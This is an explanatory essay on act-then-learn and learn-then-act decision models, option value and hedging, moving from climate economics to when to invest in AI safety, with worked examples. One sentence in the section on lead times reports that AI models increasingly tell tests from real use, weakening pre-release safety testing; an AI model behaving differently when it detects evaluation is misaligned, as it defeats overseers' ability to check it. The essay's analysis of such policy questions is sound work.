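# Act-then-learn and learn-then-act models: from climate policy to the timing of AI safety investment

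## What act-then-learn and learn-then-act models compare

Act-then-learn and learn-then-act models are small mathematical models of a decision under uncertainty. In an act-then-learn model, the decision-maker makes a first choice before finding out how serious a problem is and can adjust afterwards, while in a learn-then-act model, the decision-maker finds out before choosing. Climate economists took up the pair in the early 1990s, when nobody could estimate precisely how much damage global warming would do or what limiting it would cost. Economists and AI researchers have since asked the same question about artificial intelligence, namely whether to pay for safety research and regulation now or wait until it is clearer what AI systems will be able to do.

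People who know the technology well disagree on this question. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent, and expects the main disagreements about the danger to stay open until it is too late to change course. Irving, who was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced AI, wants a pause in development now. Others worry that governments will spend money and write rules for dangers that never come. *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (prof serious, 2026), a blog post by a chartered engineer, warns that rules founded on speculative harms can entrench assumptions, protect incumbents and obstruct the experiments that would show where the risks lie. The engineer would rather invest in the technical capacity to notice harm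 as it emerges and step in quickly. Fortune (2023) reported that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had compared worrying about the safety of human-level AI with asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had invented the turbojet yet, and engineers later made it extremely reliable.

Legislators already have to choose between acting early and waiting for more evidence. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has proposed a law to slow the development of advanced AI, while Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders are pushing a bill that would ban "superintelligent" AI and pause advanced development until federal safeguards are in place. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped to produce, describes such lawmakers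 as facing an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm.

Act-then-learn and learn-then-act models take the probability of a danger as given and are used to work out when to respond, so they cannot settle the part of the dispute that is about whether the danger exists. The machine-learning researcher Michael I. Jordan regards superintelligence as a science-fiction term, according to Cerf's interview with him, *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026). LeCun is just as dismissive of extinction, according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). Yet The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see* lists LeCun among the supporters of Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement that urges preparation for AI's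 effects on the economy. One person can reasonably want early action on one danger and none on another.

### Why climate policy raised the problem first

*Sequential Climate Change Policy* (Parson and Karwat, 2011) attributes the difficulty of climate policy to the combination of slow systems and large uncertainties. New investments and habits take time to spread through an economy, so a policy adopted today lowers emissions only gradually. Those emissions add to a stock of greenhouse gases that also changes slowly, and the oceans delay warming by absorbing a great deal of heat. Even extreme cuts may take decades to have a discernible effect on the climate. Meanwhile, nobody knows exactly how large the warming will be, what damage it will do or what it will cost to prevent. Severe warming or cheap controls would favor earlier and deeper cuts than mild warming or very expensive controls would.

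Long lags or uncertainty alone would be manageable. A government facing long lags but no uncertainty could set the whole schedule of cuts today and carry it out. If it faced uncertainty but no lags, it could deal with each year's harm as it appeared, using that year's knowledge, and would never need to prepare. When it faces both, it has to act before the harm appears, relying on projections that may be wrong, and revise its efforts as it learns more. Parson and Karwat call such decisions sequential.

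In AI, the long lag is probably in the response rather than the damage. Greenhouse gases do their damage over decades, whereas a dangerous AI system might do its damage soon after somebody builds it. Responding takes longer because it requires research on how to control such systems, and laws and inspectors to enforce what the research recommends. The *lead time* of safety work is the time it needs before it gives any protection. Bengio and colleagues find it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. They also report that safety testing before release has become harder to do reliably, because models more often distinguish a test from real use. If lead times were close to zero, the advice to watch closely and react fast would be hard to fault, however great the uncertainty. Much of the disagreement between Irving and the engineer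 is about how fast a useful reaction can be.

Most of the large climate-economy models could not represent a sequential decision. Some optimized each period separately and ignored later ones. Others fixed the entire policy path in a single calculation, with no way to revise it later. Parson and Karwat say a model of sequential decisions needs at least two decision points separated in time, knowledge that changes between them, and a decision-maker who cares about the future. Most studies that met these conditions used the simplest setup, with one decision-maker, two dates and a single choice at each date of how strict policy should be.

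### The two sequences and the value of information

Let *x* be the first choice, *y* the second, *s* the true state of the world (mild or severe warming, harmless or dangerous AI) and C(*x*, *y*, *s*) the total cost of how things turn out. In an **act-then-learn** (ATL) problem the decision-maker picks *x* knowing only the probabilities of the different states, then learns *s*, then picks *y*. The lowest expected cost is

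ATL = min over *x* of E[ min over *y* of C(*x*, *y*, *s*) ]

where E is the average over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. In a **learn-then-act** (LTA) problem the answer arrives before the first choice, so the decision-maker can fit both choices to it:

LTA = E[ min over *x* and *y* of C(*x*, *y*, *s*) ]

The expected cost under LTA is never higher than under ATL, because someone who knows *s* can still make the choice they would have made without knowing it, and would change it only to lower the cost. The difference, ATL minus LTA, is the **value of information**, which is how much the expected cost falls if *s* is learned before the choice is made. The best first choice under ATL is often a hedge, somewhere between the choices that would suit each possible state.

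The rule that knowing first does no harm holds for a single decision-maker. Parson and Karwat note that when several countries negotiate over emissions, some simple models imply that the prospect of learning can obstruct cooperation, so that information lowers the countries' collective welfare. This exception could also matter for AI policy, which involves rival governments and companies, but the basic models leave it out.

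LTA is a benchmark for how well things would go for someone who had the answer today. In public debate people often confuse it with **waiting**, which is a policy within an ATL problem. Someone who waits does little at the first date and decides at the second, once evidence has arrived. Anyone can choose to do this, but it does not bring the answer forward, so it is not a way to adopt LTA.

Webster and Jacoby (2000), in *Should we wait for more data*, described a climate policy debate often framed as a choice between acting now and waiting until uncertainty had shrunk. They gave the example of a 1991 exchange in the geophysics periodical *Eos*, in which Risbey and colleagues argued with Schlesinger and Jiang. Webster (2002), in *The curious role of "learning" in climate policy*, found that the argument for waiting relied on an unstated assumption that people who will know more later should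 do less today. Webster showed that this does not follow in general, and a small calculation is enough to show why.

### A worked example

In this invented example, dangerous AI arrives with probability 0.1 and causes $1,000 billion of harm if nobody has prepared. A program of safety work costs $10 billion, and the government can carry it out once, either early or late. Early work halves the harm. If the government waits for news that the danger is real, the work costs the same but removes only 30 percent of the harm, because there is less time to finish it and put it to use. The news is free and always correct. The government wants to minimize expected cost.

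| Policy | Cost if dangerous AI arrives (probability 0.1) | Cost if it does not (probability 0.9) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait for the news, then do the work | 10 + 700 = 710 | 0 | 71 |
| Act now | 10 + 500 = 510 | 10 | 60 |
| Know the truth at once (LTA) | 10 + 500 = 510 | 0 | 51 |

The first three rows are policies that the government can choose. Acting now is the best of them, so the ATL cost is 60. A government that knew the truth at once would do the early work only if the danger were real, at an expected cost of 51. Information is therefore worth 60 − 51 = 9. This equals the expected waste it would prevent, because a government that acts now has a 90% chance of spending 10 on a danger that never comes.

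If the government waits to find out whether the danger is real, it avoids the expected waste of 9, but its cost is 71, which is 11 more than if it acts now. Waiting gives up 200 of protection in the one case in ten where the danger is real, an expected loss of 20, and 20 − 9 = 11. Waiting also costs 20 more than LTA. In both, the government spends money only when the danger is real, but if it waits, it spends the money after the best moment has passed.

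The result depends on how much harm late work can remove. If it removed 45 percent instead of 30, waiting would cost 56 and would beat acting now. The two policies tie at 41 percent. Waiting would also be better if the probability of danger were low enough, even if late work removed 30 percent of the harm.

LeCun's turbojet comparison amounts to a claim about how much harm early work can prevent. Suppose that safety research on machines nobody has built yet is mostly guesswork and removes only 20 percent of the harm. Acting now then costs 10 + 80 = 90, against 71 for waiting. The LTA cost is also 71, since even a government certain of the danger would save its money until the late work became possible. Waiting therefore does as well as knowing at once, because early knowledge has no use, and treating the two as the same does no damage. Anyone who treats them as the same in the real case needs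 an argument that safety work loses nothing by starting late. The turbojet comparison is such an argument, but it is weaker than it looks, since engineers could test turbojets, watch some of them fail and improve the next ones, while Irving is concerned about a failure that leaves nobody to make improvements.

### Irreversibility and the sources of learning

The choice in the example is hard because neither mistake can be undone. **Irreversibility** means that a choice cannot be undone, or can be undone only at great cost, when the news turns out bad. The government that acts early cannot get its 10 back if the danger never comes, and the government that waits cannot recover the 200 of protection. Parson and Karwat contrast this with an ordinary business investment, where a firm that builds cannot take back its decision but a firm that waits can still build later. Climate policy has irreversibilities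 on both sides, sunk costs from doing too much and lasting damage from doing too little, so theory alone cannot determine whether the prospect of learning should lead to more or less early action.

In a climate exercise from the textbook *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), students work through the same trade-off between acting now and waiting for information. Waiting becomes the better policy as the later signal becomes more informative. The students then add a penalty to the waiting branch only, because carbon builds up during the delay and makes later cuts more costly. Once the penalty is large enough, acting now is better even though the later signal is still very informative.

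The source of the learning also matters. Parson and Karwat borrow three terms from the economist Charles Kolstad. **Autonomous learning** comes with time, whatever anyone does, for example from another decade of temperature records or another year of watching AI products that companies would have released anyway. **Purchased learning** comes from paying for research. **Active learning** comes from other actions people take, such as using a technology or changing emissions. *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* uses active learning to argue that even people who doubt that emissions cause warming have a reason to cut them, because the cut would generate information about what causes warming.

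Most of the climate studies assumed autonomous learning, and so does the worked example. With purchased learning, the government would also have to count the cost of the research. A study that gave a definite answer in time for the early work would be worth up to 9, but it would be worth nothing if it finished only when the free news was due. Active learning can do more to weaken the case for waiting. If evidence about the danger appears only when somebody acts, a government that does nothing at the first date will know no more at the second. Its best option then is to do the late work without that evidence, at an expected cost of 10 + 70 = 80 instead of 71.

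## Option value on both sides: Arrow and Fisher's preserved land and Pindyck's factory

Economists worked out how to value irreversible choices well before they applied the idea to the climate. Two papers from 1974 showed that a planner who expects to learn more should be slower to destroy something irreplaceable than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis suggests. Later work on business investment used the same reasoning to show that a company should often delay building a factory that looks profitable. In AI policy, the argument for preserving land tends to favor holding back dangerous systems, while the argument for delaying the factory tends to favor delaying spending on safety work.

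### Land that nobody can restore

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, addressed the complaint that studies of pollution damage treated an uncertain process as certain. In their model, a planner can develop wild land now or wait and learn more about its value in its natural state. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Because a planner cannot restore a forest after cutting it down, only keeping it leaves the choice open.

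Two periods are enough to show what follows, as in Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013). Let D0 and D1 be the benefits of developed land in the first and second period, which the planner knows. Let V0 be the benefit of wild land in the first period and V1 its benefit in the second, which the planner learns only when the second period begins. All amounts are present values, meaning that future benefits are already discounted. Developing now yields D0 + D1 and leaves no further choice. A planner who keeps the land gets V0, learns V1 and then takes whichever of V1 and D1 is larger. Developing now is better only if

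D0 + D1 > V0 + E[ max(V1, D1) ]

or, after subtracting D1 from both sides,

D0 − V0 > E[ max(V1 − D1, 0) ]

The left side is what the planner gains in the first period by not waiting. The right side is the expected regret, which is how much more the land would have been worth if left wild, averaged over all cases and counted as zero in those where it would have been worth less.

A planner who forgets that news is coming replaces V1 with its average and asks only whether D0 − V0 exceeds max(E[V1] − D1, 0). That test is never harder to pass and is usually easier. In the average, the cases where wild land proves worthless offset the cases where it proves precious, whereas a planner who learns V1 first can develop in the former and preserve in the latter. The difference between the two tests is the **quasi-option value**, the extra value of keeping a choice open because information is expected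 before it must be made:

QOV = E[ max(V1, D1) ] − max( E[V1], D1 )

It is never negative, and it is zero if no possible news would change the decision.

Suppose, in an invented case, that developed land yields 60 in each of two periods. Wild land yields 50 in the first period and then either 100 or 0, with equal odds. Developing now is worth 120 and preserving the land for both periods is worth 100 on average, so a planner who compares only these two options will develop. It is better to preserve the land for one period and decide once its second-period yield is known, which is worth 50 + (100 + 60)/2 = 130 on average. Developing early gains 10 in the first period but loses 20 on average in the second. That 20 is the quasi-option value, the difference between the average second-period yield if the planner learns before deciding (80) and the best average yield if the planner doesn't (60).

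None of this requires the planner to dislike risk. Henry proved that a risk-neutral planner who replaces uncertain amounts with their averages will take irreversible decisions too often. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) found strong support for Henry's result among its subjects, so people seem to grasp the point in practice. The proof is simplest for an all-or-nothing choice. The result needs further conditions for choices of degree, and *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* examines a sufficient one, known as Epstein's theorem.

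It is less clear how much quasi-option value matters in real decisions. OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues. They found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that it mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests are worth to people in other countries.

### The factory that can wait

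A company that can put off building a factory is in much the same position as the planner, since it can't recover its money once it has built. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck 1990) uses this point to criticize the net present value rule taught in business schools. Under this rule, a manager adds up a project's expected income, discounting later income, and invests if the total is at least as large as the cost.

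The example in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) is a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. (Pindyck's 1990 paper has the same factory at half these amounts.) A widget sells for $200 now. From next year it will sell for either $300 or $100 forever, with equal odds, and the interest rate is 10 percent. The average price stays at $200, so the net present value (NPV) of building now is

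NPV now = −1,600 + 200 + 200/1.1 + 200/1.1² + … = −1,600 + 2,200 = 600

If the company waits a year, it will build only if the price has risen:

NPV of waiting = 0.5 × (−1,600/1.1 + 300/1.1 + 300/1.1² + …) ≈ 773

Building now would make a profit, but waiting is worth about $173 more. As Pindyck explained in *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust* (2005), the usual rule is mistaken because the manager compares investing today with never investing. A company that can postpone the decision holds a **real option**, the right to invest later without any obligation. It uses up that option when it builds, so the option's value is part of the cost of building now. The full cost is $1,600 + $773 = $2,373, which is more than the $2,200 the factory is worth. Dixit and Pindyck's investment rule is to go ahead only when a project is worth at least its direct cost plus the value of the option given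 up.

The $173 combines three amounts. By waiting, the company loses $200 of sales in the first year, but paying for the factory a year later saves it about $145 in today's money. The freedom to cancel if the price falls is worth another $227 on average, because a factory selling widgets at $100 would be worth $455 less than it cost. The $300 price doesn't affect any of these amounts, so the advantage of waiting depends on the size of the loss it might avoid. If the good price were $400 instead, building now and waiting would both be worth $500 more, and waiting would still be worth $173 more than building now.

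That $227 is the factory's quasi-option value, while the $173 is what Dixit and Pindyck call the option value. Traeger distinguishes the two concepts, which economists had sometimes treated as one. Quasi-option value measures how much the news is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. Dixit and Pindyck's measure also subtracts the cost of waiting.

| | Land | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 120 | 600 |
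| Wait, with no news coming | 110 | 545 |
| Wait for the news | 130 | 773 |
| Quasi-option value | 20 | 227 |
| Dixit and Pindyck's option value | 10 | 173 |

(Amounts are rounded.)

A positive quasi-option value is therefore not enough to justify delay. In the invented AI example of the previous section, free news lowered the expected cost of waiting from 80 to 71, a quasi-option value of 9. The government should still have acted at once, because acting at once cost only 60.

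The widget company should also build immediately if the factory costs less than about $1,283, because the lost year of sales then matters more than the chance to cancel. Pindyck adds that some companies cannot wait long, because a patent may be about to expire or a competitor may be about to enter a market that has room for only one firm. Greater uncertainty strengthens the case for waiting. In a more realistic model in Pindyck's 2005 paper, a factory costs $100 million to build and its value fluctuates randomly. The company should wait until the factory is worth $200 million if its value typically varies by 20 percent a year, or about $272 million if it varies by 30 percent.

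### Climate policy contains both irreversibilities

In the land problem, the irreversible harm comes from acting. In *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, Fisher and Hanemann (1986) examined irreversible harm from failing to act. Their example is a lake polluted by nutrients, where a less desirable species may permanently replace the trout, even if the water recovers. A city that cleans up its sewage can go back to polluting if it learns that the lake was never in danger, but if it does nothing and the trout disappear, later controls will not bring them back. The prospect of better information is therefore a reason to start early.

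Fisher and Hanemann also give a general test, in which the prospect of learning strengthens the case for acting now if later news is worth more to someone who acts now than to someone who waits. It weakens the case for the widget company, because news about prices is useless to the company once it has built. It strengthens the case for the city as long as cleaning up is easy to stop. If the city has to pay for a treatment plant that it can never resell, it is partly in the widget company's position too.

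Climate policy involves both kinds of irreversibility. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, and most of the money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered. Pindyck (2020), in *What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change*, thinks no one knows enough about the climate to say which matters more.

A small example in the same paper shows that the choice between cutting emissions now and waiting can depend on how much of the gas stays in the air. Society decides today, and again in 40 years, whether to spend 6 percent of GDP to cut that period's emissions from 10 units to 2. By the second date everyone knows whether the gas is harmless or damaging, which are equally likely. If it is damaging, M units in the air destroy a share 1 − 1/(1 + 0.03M) of GDP. Suppose half of today's emissions disappear within the 40 years. If society waits and the gas proves damaging, it cuts emissions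 at the second date, ends up with 7 units in the air and loses 17 percent of GDP. Had it also cut emissions today, it would have 3 units and lose 8 percent. Cutting today therefore saves 9 percent if the gas is damaging, or 4.5 percent on average, which is less than the 6 percent it costs, so waiting is better. If none of the gas disappears, the expected saving is more than 7 percent and society should cut now. If the cut then cost 8 percent instead of 6, the two choices would be about equal.

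Learning whether the gas is harmful hardly affects the first choice, although Pindyck presents the result as a contest between the two irreversibilities. If society would never find out, cutting emissions today at a cost of 6 percent would still save 4.5 percent in the version where half of the gas disappears, and about 7 percent in the version where all of it stays. The choice depends on how long the gas lasts, so lasting damage is a reason to act early even for someone who expects to learn nothing.

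A company that waits can build the same factory next year, but a country that waits to cut emissions can no longer cut this year's. The factory argument fits climate spending better when the money goes into long-lived equipment, such as a power plant, that the country could build later instead.

Pindyck's separate argument for early action is that cutting emissions works like insurance. Damage probably rises faster than temperature. Under an invented damage formula, a certain warming of 2°C costs 4 percent of GDP, while a one-in-four chance of 8°C, with no warming otherwise, has an expected cost of 10 percent, even though the average warming is the same. This argument does not depend on learning either, and learning is not guaranteed. Pindyck notes that uncertainty about how strongly carbon dioxide warms the planet grew between the 2007 and 2014 reports of the IPCC, the UN's climate science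 panel.

### Which AI decisions cannot be undone

People invoke irreversibility on both sides of the AI debate, often loosely. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, complains that the concept is poorly defined, because time runs in one direction and every loss is therefore irreversible in a sense. The land and factory examples suggest a narrower test. A choice has an option cost if it takes away a later choice that someone might want to make once the news arrives. The widget company never recovers the $200 of sales it loses by waiting, but it can still build, so the $200 is an ordinary cost of delay.

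Most of the benefits lost by slowing AI are like the factory's lost sales. If a rule delays a useful medical system for five years, some patients the system would have saved will die. That loss is permanent and should be counted in full, and it may well be large enough to decide the matter. But the government can lift the rule when better evidence comes in, so there is no additional loss of option value to count. There would be if the delay closed an opportunity for good, such as a market that a country's companies could never re-enter. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, which is a general discussion and not about AI, makes the same allowance for opportunities that delay can close.

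Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, comes closest to developing wild land. A company that runs a model only on its own computers can withdraw it if users discover a dangerous application. Once it publishes the weights, other people have copies that it cannot recall. Delaying publication has a quasi-option value if further testing might reveal something new that the company would act on. That value shrinks if a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, because the dangerous application will then be available anyway.

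Engineers could shut down some AI systems that escape control and repair the damage, but the extinction that Irving fears is irreversible. *Option value*, an introductory guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions that people have used the concept to argue for reducing existential risk. The strength of that argument still depends on the probability of a bad outcome, because the expected regret in the land problem is that probability multiplied by how bad the outcome would be. LeCun, who has no concern about extinction, can therefore accept the whole derivation and still see little reason to hold back.

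Much of the spending on safety research differs from spending on the factory because it pays for salaries and computing time, which the government can stop buying. Pindyck distinguishes a sunk cost, which a firm cannot recover even if it closes, from a fixed cost, which ends when the firm shuts down. In one of his examples, a firm thinking of entering an uncertain market for two periods could afford about 22 per period if it were free to quit after the first, but only about 17 per period if it had to commit to both. The government in the previous section's example would also benefit from being able to quit. If it learned halfway through the early program that there was no danger and canceled the rest, it would waste 5 instead of 10, and the expected waste would fall from 9 to 4.5. It still could not recover the time researchers had already spent, which they might have used for other work.

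Research, unlike a factory, can also create options. Dixit and Pindyck's *Options approach to capital investment* (1995) argues that companies using simple calculations may therefore spend too little on research and development. Early work on how to inspect or contain AI systems might be worth paying for even if it prevents no harm directly, because a government without such methods can do little when bad news arrives. If a firm must start a research program to learn whether it will work, Pindyck notes, the uncertainty is a reason to invest early. If firms can learn from each other's experience, each has a reason to let the others go first, and possibly none will invest. AI companies that hope to copy each other's safety methods could end up in the same position.

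Regulation is harder to classify as reversible or irreversible. Critics of recent AI bills who use real-options reasoning would prefer legislatures to wait before passing one. A legislature can repeal a law, but repeal may be difficult if companies that have paid to comply come to like a rule that keeps out newcomers. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on whether a decision's effects would fade by themselves and whether people could reverse them if they tried. By that standard, a law that expires after three years unless the legislature renews it gives up much less option value than a permanent law with the same requirements.

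## Hedging before the answer is known: Manne and Richels on greenhouse insurance

The wild-land planner and the widget company can only act or wait, but a government worried about the climate can also cut emissions a little. Climate economists who included this option in their models usually found a modest first step better than doing nothing or starting the full program. Alan Manne and Richard Richels, two American energy economists, called such a step insurance. It costs little compared with the harm it might prevent, and the government can do more or less once it knows how serious the problem is.

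### Two decision trees and seven models

Manne and Richels developed the idea in their 1992 book *Buying Greenhouse Insurance*, which combined a model of energy technologies with a model of the wider economy. They looked for the cheapest mix of cutting emissions, developing better technology and resolving the scientific uncertainty. Ha-Duong (1998), in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*, calls them pioneers of sequential decisions in climate models. The government in their model did not yet know how far it would have to cut emissions. They assigned a 60 percent probability to no limit, and probabilities of 24 and 16 percent to two possible cuts from 1990 emissions.

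Ha-Duong objects that Manne and Richels never compared their hedge with the best policy for a government that knew from the start it would have to make the average cut. That government would also make some early cuts, so only the difference between the two policies is a response to uncertainty.

By 1995, Manne and Richels had a newer model called MERGE. Their book *The Greenhouse Debate* (1995) describes a sensible hedge as a balance between the risks of waiting and of acting too soon. Manne then compared MERGE with six other models in a chapter of Nakićenović, Nordhaus and colleagues' *Climate Change* (1996). All seven teams considered the same two possible worlds. In the mild one, each model kept its usual assumptions. In the severe one, a doubling of carbon dioxide warmed the planet by 2.3°C more than the model normally assumed, and a given amount of warming did 7.8 times as much damage.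 These values represented the worst 5 percent of two surveys of expert opinion. The teams treated the higher warming and the higher damage as independent, so the severe world had a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. In the act-then-learn version, the government found out which world it was in just after 2020.

The teams left out uncertainties that would not affect choices before 2020. Economic growth late in the century, for example, could greatly affect emissions then but would hardly affect what a government should do in 2000.

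In the typical model, a government that knew the truth would set a carbon tax of about $10 a ton in 2000 if the world was mild and about $100 if it was severe. A government that did not know would start at $5 to $10 in most of the models and raise the tax over time. Holding global emissions constant before 2020 was not worthwhile in any of the seven models. After 2020, the tax fell if the world proved mild and jumped above $100, in some models above $1,000, if it proved severe. Emissions then fell almost to zero by 2100 in four of the models.

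Each year's emissions are a small fraction of the carbon dioxide already in the air, so a government could start slowly and make up for much of the delay with deeper cuts later. The cost of catching up would depend on how quickly the economy could change. In MERGE, for instance, owners cannot convert a power plant from one kind to another after building it. Manne compared the government to a driver in fog, who should keep moving at a speed that suits how far ahead the road is visible and how fast the car can brake. "Delay should not be confused with inaction," he wrote, recommending the modest tax together with research on climate science and low-carbon energy.

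### How much of the tax was insurance

The severe world accounted for very little of the recommended tax. Weighting the two taxes by their probabilities gives 0.9975 × $10 + 0.0025 × $100, or about $10.23, so the possibility of disaster adds about 23 cents to the $10 tax that the mild world already justifies. This calculation is rough, but Yohe, in *Hedging and tolerable windows*, likewise read the results of the seven-model exercise as showing that hedging against very costly but improbable events added only a small premium to the efficient carbon tax.

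That premium is small partly because the teams treated the world as mild unless both quantities fell in their worst 5 percent. If the two are independent, there is a 9.5 percent chance that exactly one does. Yet when the teams assumed high damage and ordinary climate sensitivity (the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide), stabilizing or reducing emissions within a few decades was already desirable. If the severe world had a probability of 5 percent, the same weighted average would be $14.50, and at even odds it would be $55. The case for a hedge in AI policy is just as sensitive to the odds, and Irving's 50 percent is 200 times the probability that the climate teams gave to their severe world.

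Later estimates supported immediate action but differed on how strong it should be. Gary Yohe and co-authors found in 2004 that an immediate carbon price of about $10 a ton was robust to a wide range of uncertainties. Parson and Karwat report this result and also cite a study by Harvey, who found that strong early cuts would turn out to be unnecessary only with the most favorable findings about climate sensitivity and the threshold for dangerous warming.

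### When a strong start is cheaper

*A sequential-decision strategy for abating climate change* (Hammitt, Lempert and Schlesinger, 1992) compares the total cost of two first steps governments could take between 1992 and 2002. They could make moderate emissions cuts by saving energy, or aggressive cuts by saving energy and switching fuels. The paper assumes that governments would later set a limit on global warming and meet it as cheaply as possible, and it does not estimate the damage from warming. Which first step cost less overall depended on the limit and on climate sensitivity.

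| Warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide | Aggressive start is cheaper if the limit is below about |
|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 2.9°C |
| 2.5°C | 2.1°C |
| 1.5°C | 1.5°C |
| 0.5°C | 0.9°C |

With a limit of 2°C, the aggressive start is cheaper if the sensitivity is 2.5°C or 4.5°C, and the moderate start is cheaper if it is 1.5°C or less. The IPCC's range in the 1990s was 1.5°C to 4.5°C, so the scientific uncertainty was wide enough to reverse the choice. To choose, a government would also have needed a probability for each sensitivity and a rough idea of the cost of each mistake.

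Both of the first steps that Hammitt and his co-authors consider involve cuts, so their work cannot show whether to do anything at all. Two of them, Lempert and Hammitt (1993), took up the wider question of what to do first in *Global warming, let's take this decade to prepare*. They thought that research on low-emission technology, institutional reform and technical aid to developing countries mattered more in the near term than targets and timetables for emissions. Such research, reform and aid would all make later cuts easier if the news about warming was bad.

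### Why the best first step lies between the extremes

Let *x* again be the first choice, here an amount of early effort, and *s* the true state of the world. For each state, some amount *x*ₛ would have been best. Suppose the cost in each state keeps rising as *x* moves away from *x*ₛ in either direction. If the government does less than the smallest *x*ₛ, slightly more effort would lower its cost in every state, and if it does more than the largest, slightly less effort would. The best choice under uncertainty therefore lies between the smallest and largest *x*ₛ, inclusive.

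A common simplification is to let the cost of a mistake grow with its square, so that missing by twice as much costs four times as much. The loss in state *s* is then (*k*/2)(*x* − *x*ₛ)², where *k* measures how costly mistakes are. If *k* is the same in every state, which has probability *p*ₛ, the best choice is the average

*x*\* = Σ *p*ₛ *x*ₛ

and the value of information is the loss that remains on average after making that choice:

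ATL − LTA = (*k*/2) Σ *p*ₛ (*x*\* − *x*ₛ)²

Learning the truth early is worth a lot only if the government would act very differently depending on what it learned and a wrong start is expensive to correct.

In 1997, William Nordhaus and David Popp used a probabilistic model called PRICE to estimate the value of getting the answer sooner for climate policy. They put it at $1 billion to $2 billion for each year gained. At that rate, a research program that brought the answer forward by ten years would be worth $10 billion to $20 billion. Three-quarters of the value came from resolving two uncertainties, the damage from climate change and the cost of cutting emissions. Damage was also important in Manne's comparison, where it affected the best emissions path more than climate sensitivity did.

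Nordhaus and Popp assumed the answer would come at no cost. Hwang, Tol and Hofkes, in *Active Learning and Optimal Climate Policy*, let the government buy better temperature measurements, and found it should spend far more on them than governments do. They put the yearly running cost of the world's temperature instruments at about $450 million in 2005, less than half of what Nordhaus and Popp thought learning the answer one year earlier was worth.

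Newer models apply the same reasoning to more specific choices. Morris, Srikrishnan and colleagues, in *Hedging Strategies* (2018), studied how much new electricity capacity in the United States should be carbon-free before anyone knows how strict future emissions limits will be. Building too much wastes money on unneeded plants, while building too little requires drastic emissions cuts later. In an earlier summary of the work, Morris describes a first decision covering 2010 to 2020, after which the government learns the limit it must meet by 2030. *Delayed Action and Uncertain Targets*, which also looks for a hedge against an unknown future target, identifies short-term inaction as the key factor. This result leaves less room for delay than Manne's, in which the government could put off most of the work until 2020.

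The Electric Power Research Institute, where Richels worked, also built a version of MERGE in which both climate sensitivity and damage are uncertain (*CO2 Mitigation for Climate Risk Management*). Hedging models were still the exception when Blanford (2015) presented results from MERGE and complained that nearly all studies of emissions cuts calculated the cost of meeting a fixed target with perfect foresight.

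### Does the result depend on smooth costs?

A skeptic could object that the modelers assumed their conclusion. If a government can choose any amount of effort, and the first small amount costs almost nothing, it is not surprising that the best amount is greater than zero.

The objection is largely correct about zero cuts. In the model by Hwang and his co-authors, cutting a fraction μ of emissions costs a share of output proportional to μ raised to a power. In climate models of this kind, the power is above 1. If it were 2, cutting 1 percent of emissions would cost a hundredth as much as cutting 10 percent, and the first ton would cost almost nothing to cut. Any expected damage is then enough to justify some cut. Setting the power above 1 is an assumption, though a reasonable one for climate policy, since an economy has many cheap ways to save a little energy.

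When even the first step of a hedge costs money, a small chance of danger may not justify any hedging. Suppose, as an invented example, that if AI proves dangerous, spending *z* billion dollars on safety research now prevents 100 × ln(1 + *z*) billion dollars of harm, and that research done later comes too late to help. The first dollars do the most good. If the danger has probability *p*, the best budget is 100*p* − 1 billion dollars, or nothing if that is negative. At a probability of 10 percent, the government should spend $9 billion, compared with $99 billion if it were certain of the danger. At 1 percent or less, it should spend nothing, because even the first dollar is expected to prevent no more than a dollar of harm.

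Now suppose the government has to choose between the full $99 billion program and no program. The full program is worthwhile only if the probability is above about 21.5 percent, so at 10 percent the government does nothing.

| Probability of danger 10%, amounts in $ billion | Any budget | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Best budget under uncertainty | 9 | 0 |
| Expected net benefit | 14 | 0 |
| Expected net benefit if the truth is known first | 36 | 36 |
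| Value of information | 22 | 36 |

The hedge vanishes, and the government would pay more for early information because it has no other way to protect itself.

In Ha-Duong's climate model, the government has only two options before 2020. It can start cutting emissions at once or stay close to business as usual for two decades. In 2020 it learns whether damage will be high or low and picks a ceiling for carbon dioxide of 450 or 550 parts per million. Because there is no middle course before then, a small change in the odds of high damage can switch the best policy from one option to the other. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, similarly found that some conclusions about option value in land development need changing once the owner can develop part of the land.

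Many indivisible choices can add up to a divisible one. Although a company cannot usefully build a third of a wind farm, the United States can make a third of its new capacity carbon-free, so Morris and colleagues could treat the carbon-free share as a matter of degree.

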